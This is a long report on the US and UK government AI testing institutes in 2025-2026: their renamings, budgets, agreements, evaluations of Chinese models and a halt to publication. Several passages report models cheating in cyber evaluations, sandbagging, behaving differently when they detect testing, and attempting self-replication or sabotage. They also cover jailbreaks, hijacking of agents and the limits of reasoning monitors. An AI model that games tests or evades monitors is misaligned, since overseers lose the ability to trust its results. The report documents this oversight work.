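The plan consists of recommendations, and McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, described its goals as nonbinding. The plan gave the centre no statute, budget or right to demand a model. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, welcomed the plan's attention to weapons risks and to the centre's work on standards. The institute also argued that both parties should prioritise ensuring that the government had the "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against those risks.

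A month before the plan appeared, the administration had asked Congress for $831.9 million for all of NIST in fiscal 2026, a cut of about $628 million (NIST, 2025). Congress gave the agency $1.847 billion instead. The Senate Appropriations Committee said the bill rejected the administration's proposal to cut research and standards work by $150 million.

According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre, with no guaranteed minimum. With that money, the centre was supposed to test the most advanced American models, examine Chinese ones, and advise on data centres, incident response and intelligence standards.

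Officials came to agree that this was too little, though not on how much was needed. At the House hearing in January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said the centre would benefit from more resources. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wanted to make the centre permanent, thought it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed raising the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, and NIST said the money would speed up innovation and promote America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to authorise $20 million a year through 2032, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill would set a funding target, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A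 separate draft bill proposed $100 million a year for three years. As of June, Congress had still not authorised the centre, according to FedScoop.

### A new name or new priorities

Several early accounts stressed continuity. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, took Lutnick to mean that the rebranded centre would not abandon safety concerns. Nextgov reported that the centre would continue to write guidance and test models, but would intervene less and take on an added international role.

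Obernolte's record supports the view that much of the change was in the name. His 2024 bill, which had Democratic co-sponsors, had already left "safety" out of the centre's name, and in early February 2025 he said he would reintroduce the bill, so dropping the word was not Lutnick's idea alone. The House committee also found in its briefing that the action plan's proposals on evaluation matched both Lutnick's statement and Obernolte's bill. The emphasis on innovation had a precedent too. When Kelly signed the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, she called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation", according to NIST.

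In July, Carvao wrote that the "one-letter shift" from AISI to CAISI was no accident. He saw a change in priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". An unnamed former senior Commerce Department official had told Axios in February that an administration "allergic" to the word safety might do no immediate harm. The official was more worried that the government would later know less about the most powerful models.

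The centre kept its tests, its agreements and its home in NIST, which supports those who saw a change of name, but Carvao is right that its purpose changed. NIST had built the 2024 strategy on the principle that beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and Lutnick replaced that principle with economic strength and national security. The change matters most when safety conflicts with the new aims, for example when a test result would embarrass an American company in front of its Chinese rivals. The centre's staff could keep running the same tests and still face more pressure over what to publish.

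The action plan asked for research on interpretability and control, and for plans to respond to AI incidents, so the administration was not interested only in speed. This complicates Carvao's account somewhat. The loss was clearer for discrimination and misinformation, which the administration was removing from NIST's guidance.

### Why the centre survived

Axios published the only direct explanation at the time, reporting on 4 March 2025 that the institute had escaped the cuts because of its staff's technical expertise, pushback in Congress and general support in the technology industry. Axios named no source, and its explanation covers one round of firings, not Lutnick's decision three months later to keep the institute under a new name. Lutnick had spoken favourably of NIST at his confirmation hearing, calling it "an essential hub of knowledge" and saying he was excited to oversee it.

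The rest is inference. The institute's legal position probably helped it survive, because Trump could end Biden's order with one line in a long list, while closing the institute required a separate decision that somebody would have to defend. The reporting rule, by contrast, was still a draft that an official had to finish, and no official had a reason to do so after 20 January.

The institute also faced little opposition, since no company had to deal with it. The reporting rule would have taken developers' time and revealed their plans to the government, whereas the testing agreements gave them expert advice they could ignore. Lobbying for the institute but not for the rule would therefore have served companies' interests. But one case cannot show that the institute survived because it lacked powers, since the two programmes also differed in cost, legal form and how far along they were.

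Musk's role is harder to judge, and no public evidence shows that he intervened. His company xAI had signed a testing agreement with the institute under Biden, but neither had announced it. Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to Biden, revealed it in a podcast interview in March 2025, while Musk's cost-cutters were threatening the jobs of the institute's staff. Some industry observers told Axios that the agreement was a good sign for the institute's future. Axios could not establish whether xAI had given the institute Grok 3, then its latest model.

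The centre survived, and competition with China was probably the main reason its role then grew. In February 2025 Carson had already defended NIST as a way to keep ahead of China, and by July the White House was using similar reasoning to justify the centre's tests. Members of Congress made the same case when they asked for more money in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), calling NIST's work on testing, security and evaluation "critically important" to America's edge in AI. The staff had learned to test Claude and o1 under a government concerned with safety, and those skills were just as useful for competing with China.

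## What the two institutes tested and published after the renaming, mid-2025 to mid-2026

Peter Kyle had promised that the UK institute's work would not change with its name, and some early readers of Howard Lutnick's statement expected the same of the US centre. Judging by what the two bodies had published by July 2026, Kyle's promise was mostly kept. The UK institute kept testing for the same dangers and did much more on loss of control, though it published nothing on bias. The US centre continued to test American models, but almost all its published reports on particular models were about Chinese ones.

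The table sorts the two institutes' main work by subject. It draws on the list of posts that the UK institute publishes as UK AISI, and on the news items that NIST lists for its AI centre, abbreviated CAISI until autumn 2026.

| Subject | UK institute before February 2025 | UK institute after | US institute before June 2025 | US centre after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, safeguards | The same, plus fraud and child sexual abuse images | Cyber and biology tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Cyber and safeguard tests of Chinese models |
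| Loss of control | A demonstration, agent tests, plans for safety arguments | Tests of self-replication, sabotage and monitoring; research grants | Tests of skill at AI development | No report devoted to it |
| Societal effects | Bias in career advice, human-like chatbots | Persuasion, emotional reliance, productivity | Marking of AI-generated content | Chinese government talking points |
| Foreign models | None named | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek-R1, unpublished | DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models |
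| Standards | Inspect, its free testing software | More free testing tools | Draft guidelines | Guidance on statistics and monitoring, work on AI agents and federal purchasing |

The British list has 25 posts from before the renaming and 63 from then until the end of July 2026. Two of the earlier posts dealt mainly with loss of control, compared with at least a dozen of the later ones, which covered subjects such as whether a model would sabotage safety research or break out of its closed environment. Titles are a crude measure, and the institute was growing, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with early reports that it had dropped the subject.

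None of the titles in either period mentions bias. The institute had barely begun studying bias when Kyle ended that work. Its one published test of unequal treatment, which compared the career advice given to richer and poorer teenagers, was part of a longer paper.

### Two years of British test results

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, was the institute's first public overview of its results. It covers more than 30 frontier systems tested since November 2023, all of them language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The testers usually ran each task ten times on each model.

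| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success at apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, late 2025 |
| Success at software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Success at 11 simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Score on open-ended biology questions, compared with people holding PhDs | 40% lower, 2022 | 60% higher, 2025 |
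| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

The biology comparison is relative. The experts scored only 38% on these questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%.

Other results came closer to showing what a model adds in real use. People with no scientific background who planned a laboratory procedure with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as people who had only the internet, though the margin of error was wide (2.8 to 7.9). The study had a comparison group, which the institute's 2023 hacking study lacked. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete a hacking task at expert level, meaning one that normally requires a person with ten years' experience. Success rates were still low on longer simulated attacks, where the model had to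 get through several stages.

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours attracted the most attention. In its press release, UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the science ministry called it "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That is accurate for the two systems compared, but the institute's wider findings were less encouraging:

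- Its testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they had ever examined.
- Some recent systems gave way far more quickly than the best one.
- Protection was usually weaker for subjects other than biology.

More capable models were not reliably safer either. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company put into them.

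The institute did not name the companies that had made the effort, although a customer or a minister would want to know which they were. It had not named companies in May 2024 either, when it first published results on safeguards. It also acknowledged that it might be underestimating what the models could do, partly because it often still lacked the access it wanted for retraining them.

The institute's societal research covered more than security in the usual sense. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In an experiment run by the institute, chatbots and ordinary internet search improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. Separate experiments found that larger models were better at changing people's political opinions,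 and that some of the methods that made a model more persuasive also made its claims less accurate.

The institute also surveyed 2,028 people about using AI for emotional support or company. A third had done so in the past year, and 4% did so every day.

Loneliness is not a national security threat in the usual sense, so in studying it the institute was still interpreting its remit broadly, as it had in its research agenda. It continued to study harms to individuals caused by the way chatbots talk to people, but dropped work on unfair treatment of groups.

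According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's results inform policy and its dealings with companies and national security agencies. The government was also "preparing for the possibility of rapid transformative impacts" from AI.

### How fast hacking ability was growing

In the December report, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could handle was doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, and it published the new figure in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

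To get this number, the institute first gives each task a length, the time a human expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out the task length at which a given model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finally, it fits a curve to the best models' task lengths over time.

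The tasks would become nearly three times as long in a year under the estimate that their length doubles every eight months, and nearly six times as long under the estimate of 4.7 months.

Two newer models then beat both trends. The six longest tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Since the longest task takes an expert only 12 hours, the institute could no longer measure the limit of these models' abilities. It did not know whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

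The institute listed several weaknesses in the estimate. It included only six long tasks, and human experts had timed themselves on those only a handful of times. The testers also limited how much text a model could process on each task to keep old and new models comparable, which made recent models look weaker than they were. However, the pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Data on general software tasks from METR, the American nonprofit tester, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

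Results on multi-stage attacks changed even more. One of the institute's simulations, called "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts. The same version completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. One of the December report's more reassuring findings was therefore out of date after about five months. Neither network had anyone defending it, so the results do not show that a model could break into a well-run company.

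This work was useful even though the institute could not make businesses follow advice on their defences. The institute had run comparable tests for long enough to notice the acceleration, and it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, which gives British businesses such advice.

### Loss of control and the Alignment Project

The self-replication tasks in the December report, part of the institute's work on loss of control, test separate skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as renting computing power. The best models did well on the early stages but poorly on the later ones, which involve setting up a copy and keeping it running. All the tasks were simplified, and the institute thought current models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world.

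It also looked for "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Models could do this when told to. To check whether they did it unprompted, the institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its own past tests, and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. In a few cases a model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. The search was only mildly reassuring because, as the institute acknowledged, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot catch sandbagging that the reasoning doesn't mention.

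By July 2026, UK AISI was also testing the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own models. That month it reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems behave as people intend. It started with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants, along with new partners and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. Each grant can be up to £1 million. According to the project's website, the £27 million was all awarded in the first round, which would make the average grant about £450,000.

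The government's factsheet on the December report directly links the project to "potential loss of control", so it is hard to argue that ministers had abandoned the subject.

But they were willing to spend less of their own money than the total suggests. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the fund. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also joined the coalition. So companies whose models the institute tests were helping to pay for one of its main research programmes. This may be a fair way to make the industry bear some of the cost, but it makes the institute a little more dependent on the companies' goodwill.

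### The American reports on Chinese models

The US centre published its first evaluation of a foreign developer on 30 September 2025. As NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* explains, the centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some public and some private. The main differences were:

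- **Ability.** The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.
- **Hijacking.** AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow an outsider's malicious instructions.
- **Safeguards.** With a common method of attack, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
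- **Political content.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The administration he served in had ordered the work, through a White House action plan that told the centre to examine Chinese models and publish the results.

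*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former official who had led AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that the centre's staff had tested a DeepSeek model before the order. They tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, when they still worked for the AI Safety Institute, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. The former official wants tighter restrictions on Chinese AI and so has reason to regret the delay, but was in a position to see it. If the account is right, the centre could already test a foreign model quickly before it was renamed, and what it gained afterwards was permission to publish.

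In December 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. In July it judged that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) in the world at its release. The Kimi K2 Thinking report covered political content, as had the earlier report on the early DeepSeek models, but the two 2026 reports did not.

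### Whether the comparisons served policy

Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, accused the centre of producing "a political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he complained that the centre had offered no evidence of backdoors or spyware, had used private benchmarks that nobody else could check, and had tested for Chinese bias but not for American bias. He also thought it had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded model, which doesn't send data anywhere. Hartford is not neutral, since he makes models without the usual refusals and believes users should have such models.

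His complaint about bias is sound. The centre did not ask American models similar questions about American politics, as it would have if it had aimed to learn which models slip political messages into their answers. Lutnick's list of functions covered only foreign influence, so the one-sidedness came from the mandate.

Hartford was wrong that the centre compared DeepSeek with no other open model, because gpt-oss is one. The centre's own figures for that comparison, which CAISI reprinted in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, nevertheless help his case:

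| Test | GPT-5 | gpt-oss (open) | DeepSeek V3.1 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |

DeepSeek was well behind GPT-5, especially at hacking, but it beat the American open model on two of these three tests. Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" depended on comparing it with the best closed models, which people could not run on their own computers.

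CAISI answered some of the criticism in its later reports. For V4 Pro, it wrote that it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, and so had not picked them for their results. It also published its rule for choosing the American model in its cost comparison, which excluded models that performed much worse or had much higher prices and left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks in that comparison. CAISI would probably not have publicised this result if it existed to flatter American companies.

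Its method for measuring the eight-month gap comes from the design of school exams. Each model gets an ability score, *a*, and each task a difficulty score, *d*. The chance that the model solves the task is then

1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability pulls ahead. The centre finds the scores that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed more than nine times in ten. The centre then looked for the American model that V4 Pro most resembled, which was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

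DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on graduate-level science and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on a private software test the centre had built, they scored 44% and 78%. A company can't train its model on the answers to a private test, but everyone else has to trust the centre, as Hartford objected. That is harder when the cabinet secretary in charge is using the results to sell American products.

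British results give some independent support. In summer 2026 the UK institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber skills similar to those of an Anthropic model from February.

The GLM-5.2 report also described its subject more fairly than Lutnick had described DeepSeek. The centre tried publicly known hijacking attacks on the model, and none succeeded. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tests where it was asked to build working attacks on software, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

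Advocates of restrictions were less careful with the evidence. The Just Security essay and *Red Lines*, a think-tank report, both claim that each new Chinese model aligns more closely with the Communist Party. The centre's test of Kimi K2 Thinking does not fit that claim. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, about the same as an older DeepSeek model, and with only 7% in English.

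The two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in "The Last Ones", while the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which no model could do a few months earlier, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The model was about to become free to download.

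The Just Security essay describes Kimi K3 as the first Chinese model to receive a standalone British assessment, after years in which the institute had published only on American systems. But Kyle had said in Munich that such results would go to allies, not the public, so the institute may have tested Chinese models earlier without publishing the results.

### Agreements with American companies

The centre published on Chinese models but tested American ones in private. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

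NIST called the agreements new, although xAI had quietly signed one under President Biden. The centre had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the action plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the older agreements as the 2024 ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some terms went further than anything announced in 2024. Companies often gave the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies may take part. Any product changes remain voluntary.

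The centre's forty evaluations are strong evidence that its main job survived the renaming, and it now had public agreements with five developers instead of two. But the public could learn less than before. In late 2024 the American and British institutes had published long technical reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. NIST's list of the centre's work does not appear to include a comparable report on any American model since. Readers could see American models' scores only where the centre compared them with a Chinese model's, and publication of those comparisons also halted later in 2026.

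The published tests also left out models' skill at AI research, which the joint tests of 2024 had covered. The benchmarks in the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 cover hacking, software, science, mathematics and, for V4 Pro, abstract reasoning. The centre may have tested this skill privately, but outsiders had no way to tell.

The UK institute also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and its partnership with Microsoft was announced on the same day as the US institute's. The UK announcement was titled "Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety", so the institute still used the word "safety" after dropping it from its name.

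### The international network changes its name

The word "safety" did disappear from the name of the group that links these institutes across countries. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments had agreed to cooperate on AI safety science, and that November they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described them as technical organisations that aim to "advance AI safety" and help governments and society understand the risks.

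The international network's other members at first refused the new name that Britain and America proposed, Rachovitsa reported in November 2025, but they accepted a new name within weeks. After a meeting in San Diego in early December, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and does not mention any disagreement.

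The new name describes what the members do together. In July 2025, before the change, they had published a joint exercise in testing AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. Early in 2026 they published a list of good practices and open questions in AI evaluation. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network as refocused on the science behind such tests. The members met again in Seoul that summer and produced another document on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

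Measurement was probably the only subject on which all ten members could still work together. The American administration disliked the word "safety" but could stay in a group about testing methods, and did. The members gave up a shared statement that the tests were meant to reduce harm, but a good method for testing an AI agent is useful to a government whatever it calls the risk.

They differ more in what they can do with a bad result. The European Union takes part through its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The office can demand information from a developer, and its parent body, the European Commission, can fine a company that breaks those rules. British or American testers who find the same fault in the same model have to ask the company to fix it.

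## Leadership changes, a halt to publication and a second renaming in the United States, 2026

No law specifies who runs the US centre or what it must publish, so officials could change both in 2026 without asking Congress. They changed the director first.

### A director for four days

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but within days it gave the job to Chris Fall. The department said Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when it picked Fall, and an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site).

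A July analysis, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, is blunter. It reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into the job, partly out of dislike for Anthropic. (Transformer covers AI policy, and its main funder is the philanthropic group Coefficient Giving.)

The centre tests the models of Anthropic, Burns's former employer, which was a respectable reason to hesitate over Burns. Britain had the same problem with Ian Hogarth and solved it by having him sell his shares. Hostility to Anthropic is a much worse reason. The centre recruits from a handful of companies, and potential recruits now have to wonder which of them will be out of favour next year.

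The technical staff changed less than the leadership. Paul Christiano, whom Gina Raimondo had appointed in 2024, was still head of AI safety in July, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was testing frontier models as before. But in May the department removed, without explanation, the part of its website describing the new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

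### The NSA decides which models count

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order lets developers offer the government early access to their most capable models. It assigned most of the work to security agencies.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations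 such as hospitals, banks and utilities can strengthen their defences before attackers obtain the model.

Thirty days would be far longer than testers usually get and about as long as the EU's code of practice recommends. But it is the maximum, and a company can offer three days or none. The order also rules out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

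The order does not name the centre. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, has a say in designing the tests and the voluntary framework, but neither official is on the list of those the NSA's director must consult about whether a particular model counts. In 2024 NSA specialists had joined the US institute's test of o1 as invited experts. Under the order, the NSA is in charge and NIST is one of several bodies to be consulted.

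There is a good case for this, because the NSA knows far more about hacking than a standards agency does and can compare a model's abilities with secret techniques. But part of the NSA's work is breaking into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that hacks well, and a company might reasonably be warier of it than of NIST.

A bigger weakness is that the threshold depends on hacking ability alone. A model that gave real help with a biological weapon, or that tended to resist its operators, would fall outside the scheme unless it was also very capable at hacking. The centre could keep looking for these problems under its own agreements with five developers, but no presidential order backed those agreements.

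### Eighteen days in June

The administration took two models off the market ten days after disavowing any licensing requirement. Five Democratic senators gave the dates in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026).

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. It cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department let a defined group of trusted partners back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

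Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had signed the letter to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The article called the result effectively a licensing regime that might spread to other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. Transformer described the government as delaying and then approving the model. The senators described it more cautiously. Formally, the administration approved nothing, since its own order disclaimed any power to do so. Still, OpenAI was not acting entirely freely, because it changed its launch plans after talking to officials who had just shut down a rival's product.

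The centre had a marginal role in these events. According to Transformer, officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the Anthropic models could do. Fall's staff seem to have tested at least one of them days before it went offline, and on the following Monday Fall held technical meetings with the company and the administration. The decisions resulted from a contest among people with influence over the president, including former AI czar David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

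A readiness mandate is meant for weeks like these. The government had skilled testers who had apparently already looked at the model, and the department above them had a legal power it could use in an afternoon, but no rule or habit connected the testers to that power. The testers could at least have put the jailbreak in context, because the UK institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had examined. If a jailbreak alone justified withdrawing a model, very few would stay on sale. However, the full security concern was never published, so officials may have known of something worse.

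In their letter, the senators asked who makes these decisions, under which law, what part the centre plays, and how a company can appeal. They wanted an answer within 30 days and, eventually, a statute. They worried less about safety testing than about unpredictability, because customers who cannot be sure an American model will still be available next month may choose a Chinese one. They noted that the shares of one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the suspension.

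### The House bill and the money

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would mostly make the centre's existing work permanent, such as managing voluntary agreements with developers, testing foreign models and, at least in theory, coordinating the rest of the government on AI risk. It would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

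The committee debated how big the centre should be. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill later on. Transformer reported another reason for the lower figure, a procedural rule that stopped members from authorising more than the $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

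The bill would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. Some members had discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), because the Commerce Department exists to help business grow and may not welcome test results that slow businesses down.

Under a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, the centre would license private auditors. Every frontier developer would have to hire one but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which most Democrats would not accept, and Transformer wrote that this had all but ended its chances in the current Congress.

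The narrower bill had wide support, and OpenAI was among those urging policymakers to give the centre more money and backing. But Obernolte expected to settle the funding before the full House voted, and in July the bill had still not passed. In November the centre was still operating on its old allocation.

| Body or proposal | Money per year |
|---|---|
| US centre, appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
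| US centre, with its share of a federal technology loan | About $15 million |
| House bill, as approved in committee | $20 million |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |
| UK institute | £66 million |

Press comparisons of the centre's budget with the UK institute's differ because they count different funds. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million that Congress appropriated and put the centre's budget at about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years, and wrote that the UK institute had almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

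Transformer also reported that the UK institute had more than three times the staff, so its budget per person was nearly twice as large. It noted that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by the Americans. This may reflect a real difference in results, but the US centre does some of its work in classified settings, and its findings might never appear in a company's public document.

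### The halt to publication

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House had reined in the centre amid growing national security concerns. The article prompted a complaint from within the president's own party. On 26 June, Budd (2026) cited it in *CAISI Letter*, which addressed reports that the centre had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the NSA's new role and asked in a letter that the centre be free to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published tests help other researchers, and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, as the centre's reports on DeepSeek had done. He addressed the letter to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and only copied in Lutnick, whose department includes the centre.

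Fall resigned on 20 July, three months into the job. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent replacement for Fall in the coming weeks.

On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick asking him to justify the leadership changes, the missing web page and the block on reports, and gave him until 1 September to reply (Khanna, 2026). His questions refer to reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but earlier in the letter he wrote that Fall resigned. Nothing in the public record shows that anyone forced Fall out.

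Khanna was most concerned that the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda in Chinese models, a task the White House's AI Action Plan had given it. He was right about the omission, but it began before the June order to stop publishing. The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, had no section on political content. Someone may have dropped those tests for a separate reason, or the staff may have run out of time.

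The halt was also only partial. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but NIST lists several later items, including the July assessment of GLM-5.2, the joint US-British test of Kimi K3, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August. After that, NIST lists guidance on methods but no evaluations of named models.

This pattern may have arisen because the instruction covered only American models, on which the centre had published no full report since 2024 anyway, or because officials allowed exceptions for results that embarrassed China or involved an ally.

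No official has publicly explained the halt. The most likely reason is the June order, which classified the government's main cyber tests a week before the Journal's report. An agency can defend withholding detailed hacking results, since a list of what a model can break into is useful to criminals. It is harder to defend withholding a summary of how well a company's safeguards held, which the UK institute continued to publish, though often without names.

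### "Super Intelligence"

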